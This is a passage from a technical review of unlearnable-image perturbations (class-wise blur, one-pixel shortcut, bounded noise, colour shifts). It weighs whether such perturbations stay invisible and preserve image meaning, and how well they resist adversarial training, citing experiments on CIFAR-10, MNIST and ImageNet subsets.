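*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) used a smaller and simpler test. Twenty students and researchers saw an original image with up to 20 altered versions and picked the five that looked closest to it. The images came from CIFAR-10 and a collection of traffic signs. The participants largely agreed with one another, but their ranking differed from a ranking by $l_1$ norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Their agreement suggests that visibility is more than a matter of individual taste and that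 a better measure should be possible. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), by Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, also concludes that $l_p$ norms do not correlate with human judgement. They collected viewers' scores for a set of adversarial images and used them to evaluate fifteen possible replacements for these norms.

LPIPS did much better in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which showed people images from seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths, and found a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and how easily people noticed the change. This seems to contradict the negative result for deep networks. One possible reason is that LPIPS has weights fitted to human judgements, which ordinary network features lack. Another is that a score can rank groups of images well and still be a poor guide to a single image. A data owner checking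 whether a particular portrait looks normal needs a score that is reliable for single images.

Viewers can also accept changes that no norm limits. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), 598 online workers saw an original image and a version with altered colours or textures for three seconds, then chose the more realistic one. They picked the altered version 47.6% of the time for colour changes and 43.3% of the time for texture changes, where guessing would give 50%. The paper concludes that workers had a hard time telling the images apart. That is fair, but each method had 600 image pairs with at least ten workers per pair, so the difference from 50% is probably more than chance, at least for texture. Workers were also judging realism, and a repainted car can look real even when viewers can see that its colour has changed.

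It's uncertain how well these results apply to unlearnable data. The papers by Oh, by Wang and Tian, by Cai and by Liu and their colleagues all rely on scores and sample pictures rather than viewers' answers. A suitable test would show people the released images at their normal viewing size, both with and without the originals. It should also show many images at once, because class-wise methods repeat the same pattern. Someone scrolling through an album might notice a dot that keeps appearing in the same corner, even if they missed it in the first photograph.

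### Limiting perceptual distance instead

A data owner could limit a perceptual score instead of a norm. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* introduces attacks that do this with LPIPS. Two well-known image-protection tools do it too. Fawkes, which protects photographs from face recognition, limits a distance based on SSIM, and Glaze, which protects artists' styles from image generators, limits LPIPS. Both add a penalty to the optimisation when the distance exceeds the limit. Limiting a perceptual score lets them change individual pixels more in areas where, according to the score, people won't notice, such as busy textures.

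A penalty sets no maximum, so the owner still has to check each finished image. Optimising against the same score that is later reported is also risky, because the search may find visible changes that the score misses. LPIPS relies on a neural network, which adversarial changes might mislead.

The owner can also combine a perceptual score with a norm limit. Cai and colleagues clip their noise to 8/255 but include SSIM in the loss that trains their noise generator. Removing only the SSIM term lowered PSNR from 39.35 to 37.17 dB and raised LPIPS from 0.016 to 0.037. Both versions had the same norm limit, so the better scores with SSIM came from where and how the method added noise within that limit.

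### What the norm is good for

Norm limits are easier to compute and enforce than limits on perceptual scores. Clipping takes one simple operation per pixel value, while LPIPS requires running the image through a network at every step. The $l_2$ norm has a simple gradient, and an $l_\infty$ limit needs none. Clipping also guarantees that the perturbation meets the limit for every image.

The norm also gives researchers a common limit for comparing methods. Cai and colleagues set every method in their visual comparison to 8/255, and Liu and colleagues made a clipped version of the class-wise blur so that they could compare it with bounded methods. A shared limit prevents a method from scoring better merely because it changes each pixel more. Images within the same limit can still differ in visual quality, as the face study shows, so a fair comparison should also report a perceptual score.

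A norm can support the claim that people see no change if the budget is small enough, and recent methods still work with smaller budgets. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on Cai and colleagues' images reached 9.41% clean test accuracy with a budget of 8/255 and 11.00% with 2/255, where PSNR is at least 42.1 dB. Wang, Tian and colleagues' method lowered the average accuracy of five networks on their ImageNet subset from 72.78% to 3.77% with a budget of 8/255, and to 6.76% with 4/255.

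Those figures are for ordinary training. When the trainer removed the finest detail from the images before training, accuracy on Cai and colleagues' data was 10.13% with a budget of 8/255 and 15.53% with 2/255. Adversarial training is another reason for owners to use a larger budget than they would if they only wanted the changes to be invisible.

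## Does an image keep its meaning when the change is large?

Once a change is large enough to see, the owner can only claim that the picture still shows the same thing. Researchers who drop the norm limit rely on this claim and argue that the owner needs nothing more.

### Why the picture has to survive

If the owner only wanted to stop the trainer, they could replace every cat photograph with a red square, every dog photograph with a blue square, and so on. A network would fit the squares perfectly and learn nothing about animals. But the squares would also be useless to everyone else, so the owner would gain nothing by publishing them.

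The owner therefore needs a second condition, that the protected data remain usable. Hapuarachchi, Lin and colleagues (2024), who study ways of learning from protected data, say the changes have to be minor so that legitimate users can still use the dataset. Li and colleagues want protected data to remain suitable for publication, sharing and human inspection. Both groups express this condition as a limit on the norm of the change.

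Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, use notation that allows a more direct version. Let $\mathcal{O}(x)$ be the label that people would give to an image $x$, or $\bot$ if they can't tell what it shows. If $x'$ is the released image, the condition is

$$\mathcal{O}(x')=\mathcal{O}(x)$$

This condition rules out the coloured squares, which nobody would label as a cat or a dog. An invisible change always keeps the image's meaning, but a visible change can too.

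### The argument for larger changes

Kim and Sandoval-Segura attribute to the inventors of the one-pixel shortcut and class-wise blur the view that unbounded perturbations are worth exploring as long as the semantic information survives. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. The owner wants people to be able to use the pictures and wants models trained on them to fail.
2. People can use a picture as long as it keeps its meaning.
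3. Some changes that exceed the usual norm limits keep the meaning.
4. A norm limit therefore rules out some changes that the owner could accept.
5. Some of those changes protect the data better, especially against adversarial training.
6. The owner should therefore drop the norm limit and require only that the meaning survives.

The weakest premise is that people can use any picture that keeps its meaning, because people do more with pictures than name what is in them. The conclusion is also hard to apply in practice, because a computer can easily check a norm limit on every image, but there is no comparable formula for meaning.

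Tramèr and colleagues prove that such a formula would be very hard to find. Suppose a distance measure always put two images with the same label closer together than two images with different labels. One labelled example of each class would then be enough to classify every other image perfectly, by giving it the label of the nearest example. Finding the measure is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier.

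An owner with a few hundred photographs can look at each one to check that it keeps its meaning after the change, but an owner with 50,000 has to pick an operation that preserves the meaning of nearly all pictures and check a sample.

### One blur for all classes

Sadasivan and colleagues offer a control experiment as their main evidence that blurring preserves an image's meaning. They blurred every CIFAR-10 training image with a single random filter, made with the same settings as the class-wise filters. They trained a ResNet-18 on these images and compared it with networks trained on the original images and on the images blurred with class-wise filters.

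| Training images | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 94.66% |
| Same filter for all classes | 90.47% |
| Different filter for each class | 18.48% |

The blur alone lowers accuracy by about 4 points, and linking the blur to the class lowers it by another 72. This is strong evidence that the link causes most of the drop. It agrees with the swap test by Kim and Sandoval-Segura, in which the blur on a test image largely determined the network's prediction.

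Sadasivan and colleagues also conclude that the blur does not destroy the dataset's semantics, but their experiment supports only the narrower claim that enough information survives for a network to learn ten broad classes. A network can tell ships from frogs partly by the colour of the background, which a blur barely affects. A blurred photograph of a ship could therefore still help a network learn what ships look like, even if the faces of people on deck were no longer recognisable.

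The four-point drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret. It nearly doubles the error rate, from 5.34% to 9.53%. Some of the drop may come from training on blurred images and testing on sharp ones, so it doesn't directly measure how much information the blur removed. The control also used only one random filter, while the class-wise version uses ten, some of which may damage the image more. Sadasivan and colleagues judged the effect on human viewers from their own impression of sample images when they chose the blur strength.

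Wu and colleagues did the reverse test for the one-pixel shortcut, showing altered images to a network trained on the originals. The network correctly classified 99.96% of the original images, 99.52% of the one-pixel images and 94.00% of the images with error-minimising noise. By this measure, the unbounded one-pixel change interfered less with recognition than the bounded noise did.

This comes closer to measuring whether the content is still there, but it also has limits. A ResNet-18 classifies only about 94% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the score of 99.96% suggests that the network had seen the originals during training, and it may have recognised some individual pictures. Fine noise that people ignore can also cause a network to misclassify an image, so the lower score for error-minimising noise does not mean that people would misread those images.

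### Large norm, same meaning

The striped image that moves by one pixel is an extreme case of a large norm with no change in meaning, but the same thing happens in more ordinary pictures. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image shows a grey square, 16 pixels wide and high, on a background that is darker by 0.5 in all three colours. Moving the square one pixel to the left changes 16 pixels on each side, or 96 colour values, by 0.5 each. The $l_\infty$ norm is 0.5, about 16 times the usual budget, and the $l_2$ norm is

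$$\sqrt{96\times 0.5^2}\approx 4.9$$

This is nearly three times the largest $l_2$ norm possible within the 8/255 bound. Yet few people would notice the move without seeing the original, and none would say the picture shows something else.

Larger shifts and rotations often leave an image's meaning unchanged too. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) assume that a handwritten digit keeps its label when it is shifted by up to 6 pixels in a 28-pixel-wide image or rotated by up to 20 degrees. They checked this assumption against people's answers and discarded the cases where it failed.

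### Small norm, different meaning

A smaller change can alter an image's meaning more than a larger one. Jacobsen and colleagues show two altered versions of a photograph of a tennis ball. One adds noise that they call imperceptible, with an $l_2$ norm of 24.3. The other replaces the ball with a strawberry, a change with a norm of only 23.2. Any $l_2$ limit that allows the noise therefore also allows the strawberry.

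To test this on people, they and Tramèr and colleagues made invariance-based adversarial examples. Unlike usual adversarial examples, these change people's answer while the model's stays the same. For MNIST digits, the procedure changes as few pixels as possible.

1. Take a digit, such as an 8, and collect all the training digits with other labels.
2. Shift, turn, slant and resize those digits, and find the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In the paper's example, it is a 3.
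3. Sort the differing pixels into groups and try changing only some of the groups. A network trained to generate digits scores how much each result looks like a real one.

The last step halves the number of changed pixels on average. For an $l_\infty$ limit, a simpler procedure moves each pixel towards its value in the target digit, as far as the limit allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

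Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of people chose the same new label.

| Alteration | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| About 26 of 784 pixels | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, automatic | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, automatic | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

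Two of these figures are probably a little high. Tramèr and colleagues report that 55 digits got a new label, 34 kept the old label and 18 had no agreed label, which adds up to more than 100. The text of the 2019 paper gives 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100, and 14 instead of 21 for the automatic changes of up to 0.3. The higher figures may include every digit for which a new label was merely the most common answer.

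The limits of 0.3 and 0.4 are about 10 and 13 times as large as 8/255. MNIST is also unusually easy to alter, because thin strokes on a plain background determine the label. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether photographs keep their meaning at 8/255. They show that the direction of a change matters as well as its size. The digits that Goodfellow and colleagues altered by up to 0.25 stayed readable, but those changes were designed to fool a model, not a person.

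The same mistake can affect a mathematical guarantee. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model whose designers had proved that it gives the original label for at least 87% of MNIST test digits under any change within 0.4. The proof was correct, but the model agreed with people on only 12% of the digits altered by hand, because the original labels were no longer right for them.

For natural images, Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier studies with smaller budgets. In one, a change of 16/255 was enough to make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. In another, changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images.

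Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that some images changed meaning at exactly 8/255. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist adversarial examples and attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The network was fooled on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, then tried to label the attacked versions of those images.

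Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

So the usual budget does not guarantee that people will give a picture the same label. But the result comes from a severe test. The 727 images are 7% of the test set, and some may have been hard to identify even before they were altered, since people made mistakes on the originals too. The attacks targeted a robust network, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on such networks mislead people more easily. The three colleagues who labelled the images are also a small and unrepresentative group.

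The effect seems much weaker on larger pictures. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used images of 256 × 256 pixels. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, each altered to make networks assign it a different wrong class. They had unlimited time to say which version looked more like, for example, a cat. With changes of only 2/255, their choices matched the networks' classifications 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

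However, people made few mistakes when asked what a picture showed, even at 16/255. The changes influenced a forced choice between two nearly identical pictures, but the object was still easy to recognise. The difference from the CIFAR-10 result could come from the larger pictures, the networks used to make the changes, or both.

Perturbations in unlearnable datasets are probably less likely to change an image's meaning than either of these experiments suggests. Error-minimising noise makes the correct label easier for a network to predict, which does not require adding features of another class. The perturbations of Fowl and colleagues do contain such features, but they come from an ordinary network rather than a robust one. A budget of 8/255 probably preserves the label in nearly all these images, though the norm limit alone does not guarantee it.

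### What "intact" can mean

So far, keeping the meaning has meant keeping the label. An owner who wants a picture to stay intact might want more than that. People might also need to see the same detail, or the picture might have to be as valuable to the owner as before. Class-wise blur would affect three kinds of picture differently:

| Picture | Same label? | Same detail? | Same value to the owner? |
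|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | Yes, it still shows a beach | No, small faces and signs may become unreadable | Often, if it is only for friends |
| Medical scan | Yes for "chest X-ray", perhaps not for "small tumour" | No | No, if doctors need it for a diagnosis |
| Artwork | Yes, it is still a portrait | No, the brushwork becomes less clear | Perhaps as a preview, but not as the work itself |

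How much detail a holiday photo loses depends on the photo's size. The 9-pixel filter that Sadasivan and colleagues use on ImageNet covers 4% of the width of a 224-pixel image. On a photo 4,000 pixels wide, the filter would hardly show, but most of its effect would probably disappear when the trainer shrank the photo to 224 pixels. To have the same effect after shrinking, the filter would have to be about 160 pixels wide. With a filter that wide, friends would still recognise a beach but might not recognise someone in the distance.

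In medical scans, even "same label" is ambiguous. A blur that leaves a chest X-ray recognisable as a chest X-ray could still hide a small tumour. On a breast X-ray, a white pixel added by the one-pixel shortcut might look like one of the tiny bright specks that can be an early sign of cancer. Even a bounded change of 8/255 could obscure a faint abnormality, which may differ from the surrounding tissue by only a few brightness steps. SORA's smaller budget for images of tissue reflects a similar concern.

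The label is almost irrelevant for an artwork, because a painter does not care whether people can still tell that a portrait is a portrait. The blur softens the brushwork and can brighten dark areas, and the original brushwork and darkness may be essential to the work. A single bright pixel would do less damage to the painting as a whole, but the painter might still object to it.

The experiments with classifiers concern only the label. To test whether an image keeps its detail, researchers could ask people questions that depend on it, such as what a sign says or whether a scan shows a fracture. An image's value depends more on its owner, so the simplest test would be to show owners the altered pictures and ask whether they would publish them.

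### Is a blurred picture worth publishing?

One objection to visible blur is that people publish pictures for others to look at. Li and colleagues warn that visible artefacts may limit the practical use of unlearnable data. For example, a photographer who visibly blurs a portfolio may keep the pictures out of a training set but lose clients.

Defenders of blurring can reply that many owners already publish degraded copies. Photographers put watermarks across their samples, and image agencies show small previews and sell the full-size files. For these owners, the relevant comparison is between a blurred preview and the one they would publish anyway.

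The control experiment supports this reply. A network trained on uniformly blurred images still reached 90.47% accuracy, so slight blur alone gives a preview little protection. Using a different filter for each class lowers accuracy to 18.48% without making the images blurrier on average. An owner who already plans to publish blurred previews therefore loses very little by blurring each class differently.

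But this only helps owners who keep a better copy for their intended viewers. It doesn't help someone who posts a selfie or a family album, because friends will see the published copy. It also doesn't help a hospital that shares scans with researchers who need the fine detail.

Class-wise blur is only safe if the owner deletes the originals, which an image agency can't do because it sells them. A single buyer who compares an original with its public preview could work out the filter and expose every preview in the class.

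## What is gained by dropping the norm limit

The main argument for dropping the norm limit is that larger changes resist adversarial training, in which the trainer minimises the worst loss within a radius $r$ of each released image.

### Why adversarial training recovers bounded data

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that if no perturbation is larger than the training radius, a model's loss on the original images cannot exceed its adversarial loss on the released ones. The proof takes one step. The released image is $x_i'=x_i+\delta_i$, with $\|\delta_i\|_p\le r$. The trainer considers every further change $\eta_i$ of size up to $r$. One of these is $-\delta_i$, which has the same norm as $\delta_i$ and turns the released image back into the original. The worst loss in the ball is therefore at least as large as the loss on the original:

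$$\mathcal{L}(f(x_i),y_i)=\mathcal{L}(f(x_i'-\delta_i),y_i)\le\max_{\|\eta_i\|_p\le r}\mathcal{L}(f(x_i'+\eta_i),y_i)$$

Averaging over all images gives the same inequality for the whole training set. If a model misclassifies at most 15% of the released images under worst-case changes, it misclassifies at most 15% of the originals. The trainer doesn't need to know how the owner made the perturbations. The result holds for any model and any norm, as long as $\delta_i$ and $\eta_i$ are measured in the same norm.

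The inequality applies to the original versions of the training images, so accuracy on new images still depends on how well the model generalises. It is also useful only if the adversarial loss becomes low. With a very large radius, the loss stays high because the model has to classify very different images the same way.

Tao and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a simple kind of data. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, one strong feature that averages $y$, and $d$ weak features that average only $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is now a small fixed number. Every feature also has noise with a standard deviation of 1. With $\eta=0.01$ and $d=40{,}000$, each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but together they are very informative, and a classifier that uses all the features is right 98.7% of the time.

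Now the owner shifts every weak feature by 0.02, so that it averages $-0.01y$. The best classifier for the altered data gives the weak features weights of the wrong sign, and its accuracy on clean data is 9.0%. Adversarial training with a radius of 0.02 prevents this. A change of that size can reverse any weak feature's correlation with the label, so the best robust linear classifier uses only the strong feature and loses the real information in the weak ones. Its clean accuracy is 84.1%.

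The trade-off is similar for photographs. In Tao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, adversarial training on clean images with a radius of 8/255 lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.62% to 85.18%. They then trained on images altered by six kinds of noise, each limited to 8/255. Accuracy was 9.40% to 61.35% with ordinary training and 82.84% to 86.74% with adversarial training. When they replaced the adversarial changes with random noise of the same size, accuracy was only 10.52% to 63.36%, so adversarial training's search for the worst change is essential.

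The theorem gives a sufficient condition, but a smaller radius is often enough. When Liu and colleagues used a radius of 2/255 on images with error-minimising noise of up to 8/255, the network reached 87.04% accuracy, compared with 88.31% on clean images. A small radius also reduces accuracy less than a large one.

### When the original lies outside the ball

If the perturbation is larger than $r$, the inequality can fail completely. Suppose the one-pixel shortcut puts a white pixel in the corner of every cat photograph, where the originals have values around 0.3. Adversarial training with a radius of 8/255 can darken that pixel only to 0.97. A network that classifies an image as a cat whenever the pixel is brighter than 0.9, and has similar rules for the other classes, has an adversarial loss near zero on the released images but is useless on clean ones.

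The same thing can happen in the Gaussian example. The owner could leave the weak features alone and take a new feature that contains only noise, adding 5 to it in class +1 and subtracting 5 in class −1. A change of 0.02 is too small to hide this difference between the classes. The best robust linear classifier gives the new feature about five times the weight of the strong feature, and its clean accuracy falls to about 58%.

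Adversarial training might even make a model rely more on a large shortcut, because it discards the weak features that compete with the shortcut. Experiments by Wu and colleagues provide some evidence of this. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, searching for each worst-case change in ten steps of 2/255.

| Training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
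| Clean | 94.01% | 82.72% |
| Error-minimising noise | 19.58% | 83.02% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 15.56% | 11.08% |
| Both combined | 16.67% | 10.61% |

Adversarial training fully restored accuracy on the images with error-minimising noise but did slightly worse than ordinary training on the one-pixel images. This disadvantage grew when Wu and colleagues also covered a random patch of each image during training, with accuracy on one-pixel data at 61.68% without adversarial training and 24.60% with it. When they used a series of random distortions instead of the patch, the figures were 71.18% and 44.86%.

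Wu and colleagues attribute the result to where the image is changed. In their view, adversarial training acts on the whole image, so it weakens noise spread across the whole image but not a change to one spot. However, class-wise blur also changes the whole image and still resists adversarial training. The size of the change at individual pixels seems to be a better explanation.

To resist adversarial training, a perturbation needs more than a large maximum change. In autoregressive noise, the largest change is on average well above 8/255, yet Liu and colleagues' network still reached 71.72% accuracy with adversarial training at that radius, compared with 80.59% on clean images. A typical value in this noise changes by only about 4.6/255, so adversarial training can cancel most of the pattern even though the noise exceeds the 8/255 limit.

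### Blur against robust bounded noise

The relevant comparison for class-wise blur is with robust error-minimising noise, which Fu and colleagues designed to withstand adversarial training. Sadasivan and colleagues compared the two at a training radius of 4/255, with a budget of 8/255 for the robust noise.

| Images and network | Clean | Error-minimising | Robust error-minimising | Class-wise blur |
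|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 48.16% | 44.40% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 87.51% | 86.48% | 65.23% | 42.98% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 91.21% | 90.05% | 48.39% | 53.02% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 83.27% | 82.44% | 81.48% | 45.95% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 64.50% | 63.43% | 27.10% | 34.34% |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-18 | 66.62% | 63.40% | 41.66% | 38.68% |

At this radius the blur has no consistent advantage. The bounded noise protects better on CIFAR-100 and with the Wide ResNet, and in two other rows the blur is ahead by only three or four points. The blur leads by a wide margin only with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121. Fu and colleagues' noise comes from a ResNet-18 and transfers badly to some other networks, while the blur doesn't depend on a source model. Those wide margins may therefore have little to do with the size of the perturbation.

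The gap appears when the trainer raises the radius to 8/255. Accuracy on the robust noise rises to 78.71%, while accuracy on the blurred images falls to 32.85%. In January 2026, with their own training settings, Liu and colleagues also found that the robust noise lost its effect. The last column below gives Sadasivan and colleagues' results for the blur.

| Training radius | Clean | Robust error-minimising | Perturbation-induced linearization | Class-wise blur |
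|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 88.31% | 29.01% | 78.15% | not reported |
| 4/255 | 86.41% | 42.84% | 83.36% | 44.40% |
| 8/255 | 80.59% | 82.67% | 79.25% | 32.85% |
| 16/255 | 60.15% | 62.88% | 58.23% | 19.32% |

This is the clearest evidence for the theorem's relevance, because the noise is the same in every row and its protection disappears by the time the radius reaches the noise budget. The steady fall in accuracy for the blur needs more cautious interpretation, because a large radius also hurts training on clean images. On the ImageNet subset, accuracy on blurred images rose slightly, from 38.68% to 40.08%, when the radius increased from 4/255 to 8/255.

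The owner can alter the images only once, but a trainer with some clean test images can try several radii and keep the best model. The fairest single figure is therefore the highest accuracy at any radius. In Sadasivan and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, this was 51.19% for the blur, at an $l_2$ radius of 0.5, and 79.65% for the robust noise, at a radius of 0.75. The trainer's best accuracy was about 28 points lower with the blur.

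The advantage of the one-pixel shortcut is less certain. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* repeated the comparison using the default settings of Tao and colleagues' code, which may use a different radius. A ResNet-18 reached 40.28% accuracy on one-pixel data, far above the 11.08% that Wu and colleagues reported. It reached 49.32% on blurred data. Both results are still well below the accuracy that adversarial training usually recovers from bounded noise.

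Bounded noise also hinders the trainer, even when adversarial training works. Liu and colleagues argue that forcing the trainer into a slow procedure that still doesn't fully recover accuracy is a practical success for the owner. With their own noise, the trainer's best accuracy was 83.36%, compared with 91.45% for ordinary training on clean images. That loss of about 8 points matters, but the model is still useful for many purposes.

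### Stronger bounded noise

The blur no longer has the advantage at 4/255. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, kept the noise within 8/255 and changed how the source model learns. They argue that Fu and colleagues' source model isn't robust, because the protective noise can be larger than the simulated trainer's changes. Their procedure alternates between two steps.

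1. Make error-minimising noise for the current source model.
2. Train the source model adversarially on the altered images, with an added penalty that pushes its predictions on clean images towards equal probabilities for all classes.

The source model therefore resembles the model an adversarial trainer would end up with if the protection worked. At a training radius of 4/255, a ResNet-18 reached 23.12% on CIFAR-10, 23.00% on CIFAR-100 and 31.64% on the ImageNet subset, and a Wide ResNet reached 18.67% on CIFAR-10. All four figures are lower than those for the blur. The blur figures come from a different paper, but both papers report the same clean baselines.

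The noise's effect still depends on the source network. With DenseNet-121, accuracy was 72.42% on Fang and colleagues' data, compared with 45.95% on blurred data. *Stable Unlearnable Example* attributes the robustness of such noise largely to the source model rather than to the noise itself. In *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on data with stable noise reached 32.43% accuracy, lower than with either unbounded method. A VGG-19 reached 65.03% with the same noise, compared with 43.74% on one-pixel data and 46.80% on blurred data.

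When an owner can alter only part of the collection, adversarial training still benefits from the protected images in every case. A ResNet-18 adversarially trained at 4/255 on only the clean 20% of CIFAR-10 reached 79.41% accuracy. Adding the other 80% raised accuracy to 84.34% when those images were blurred and to 84.84% when they carried Fang and colleagues' noise. With ordinary error-minimising noise, accuracy was about 89%, the same as if all the images had been clean.

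At a radius of 4/255, an owner who expects the trainer to use a network like the source model gains nothing by dropping the norm limit. This may not hold at larger radii, which Fang and colleagues' main tests don't cover. At 8/255, which equals the noise budget, bounded noise can protect the data only by keeping the adversarial loss itself high.

### Balls of a different shape

A perturbation that exceeds an $l_\infty$ radius protects the data only from trainers who use an $l_\infty$ ball. The theorem holds for any distance, including the number of changed pixels. If a trainer searched for the worst replacement of one pixel by any colour, the search region around each image with one changed pixel would include the original. An exhaustive search would be far too slow, but an approximate one might be practical.

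An experiment by Tao and colleagues supports this idea. They used a dataset in which each picture has a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 image, and either half is enough to tell the two classes apart. Ordinary networks rely entirely on the digit, so when the digits are random, their accuracy is about 49%, no better than guessing. Earlier researchers used adversarial training with an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.3 over the whole picture, which gave 49% to 52%. Tao and colleagues instead allowed any change to the digit and none to the image below it, which raised accuracy with random digits to between 88.6% and 91.2% across three networks.

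Here the trainer knew exactly where the shortcut was. A trainer with an unfamiliar dataset would have to find the shortcut first, and a bright pixel that recurs in the same place is easier to find than an unknown filter.

Sadasivan and colleagues tested the blur against a version of adversarial training that searches for the worst filter for each class instead of the worst noise. Accuracy was 39.05%, 46.21% and 38.48% when the search used filters 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide. They conclude that the blur resists this defence because nobody can invert it without the secret filters or the original images. But the result may also depend on the search region, since the exact inverse of a small filter is generally much larger than the filter itself, and these searches may never have included the original images.

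### Clipping the blur to 8/255

Blur and added noise differ in many ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the norm limit. The closest thing to a controlled test is Liu and colleagues' clipped version of the blur, which keeps every pixel value within 8/255 of the original. They used ordinary training on CIFAR-10, with and without the standard random crops and flips.

| Training images | No crops or flips | Crops and flips |
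|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.93% | 91.45% |
| Class-wise blur | 10.35% | 24.74% |
| Class-wise blur, clipped to 8/255 | 65.47% | 87.45% |
| Perturbation-induced linearization, 8/255 | 14.70% | 12.87% |

With crops and flips, clipping removes nearly all the protection. Clipping destroys the blur's structure as well as reducing its size, so this result doesn't show that the blur works because it is large. In the earlier example of a grey image with one bright pixel, the blur moves the bright spot one pixel to the left and raises that neighbour from 0.2 to 1. After clipping, the neighbour rises only to 0.23, the same value as most of the pixels around it, and the original bright pixel falls only from 0.8 to 0.77. The bright spot therefore stays in its original position, and little of the filter is left for a model to learn.

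The damage from clipping is probably widespread in real images, because the blur changes each pixel by well over 8/255 on average. Where a change exceeds the limit, clipping preserves only its sign, so the relation between neighbouring pixels that identifies the filter is mostly lost.

A gentler way to shrink the blur would be to mix each blurred image with its original:

$$x'=x+t\,(B_y(x)-x)$$

Here $B_y(x)$ is the image after the blur for class $y$, and $t$ is between 0 and 1. Mixing a filtered image with its original is equivalent to applying a weaker filter, so it keeps the blur's structure. Kim and Sandoval-Segura found that the largest change in an image averaged 0.54, so a typical image would need a $t$ of about 0.06 to stay within 8/255. If accuracy was still near 87%, the blur would likely owe its effect to its size. If accuracy was much lower, the clipping itself would have caused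 much of the blur's loss of effect.

The linearization noise in the last row stays within the same limit, yet it did better than the full blur in all eight settings where Liu and colleagues randomly changed the training images. It did worse only when they made no such changes. The clipped test therefore doesn't show that protection needs a large perturbation. Liu and colleagues also didn't train adversarially on either the clipped or the full blur, so their test doesn't settle whether the main reason for dropping the limit holds.

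### A method with one bounded half

*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) reports stronger resistance to adversarial training than either the blur or the one-pixel shortcut, and describes its changes as imperceptible. Only half of the method stays within the usual budget. If all of it did, the result would seriously challenge the case for dropping the norm limit.

Each image gets two changes. The first is sample-wise noise, clipped to 8/255, that makes a pretrained network predict a different class. The second is a colour shift, which adds one constant to all the red values, another to the green and a third to the blue. Every image in a class gets the same three constants, and a search chooses them so that the network again predicts the wrong class. In the full version, five checkpoints of the same network guide the search for both the noise and the constants.

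The colour shift has no norm limit, but the search penalises a shift if PSNR falls below 20 dB, SSIM falls below 0.80 or LPIPS rises above 0.03. A uniform shift of 0.1 (25.5/255) in every channel gives a PSNR of 20 dB, so the PSNR penalty allows a shift more than three times the usual budget. The SSIM and LPIPS penalties may keep it smaller.

The paper tested the two changes separately on CIFAR-10. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-18 after adversarial training:

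| Change to the images | One source model | Five saved stages |
|---|---|---|
| Noise within 8/255 | 78.91% | 77.50% |
| Colour shift | 42.47% | 28.96% |
| Both | 40.70% | 24.41% |

Nearly all the resistance comes from the colour shift. Adding the bounded noise lowers accuracy by less than five points. On a VGG-19 with one source model, accuracy was 62.96% with the noise alone and 33.61% with the colour shift alone. The method therefore supports the case for larger changes, at least against adversarial training. It also suggests that these changes need not look like damage, since a slight tint is harder to notice than a blur or a bright dot when there is no original to compare.

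The paper also tested a trainer who knows about the colour shift and adds random colour shifts during adversarial training, with limited success. However, only the pixel noise was worst-case in that test, and Tao and colleagues' results show how much weaker random changes can be than worst-case ones. If the trainer also searched for the worst colour shift, over a wide enough range, the search region would again include the original images.

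### Separating size from the other differences

The two best-known unbounded methods differ from most bounded ones in more than perturbation size. They are class-wise, don't use a source model, and overwrite or filter pixels instead of adding noise. Any of these differences could explain their resistance to adversarial training, and combining results from several papers helps narrow down the explanation.

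| Method | Norm limit | How it changes pixels | Class-wise | Source model | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 8/255 | Adds | No | Yes | 83.02% |
| Class-wise random noise | 8/255 | Adds | Yes | No | 84.57% |
| Colour shift | None | Adds | Yes | Yes | 42.47% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 1 pixel | Overwrites | Yes | No | 11.08% |
| Class-wise blur | None | Filters | Yes | No | 32.85% |

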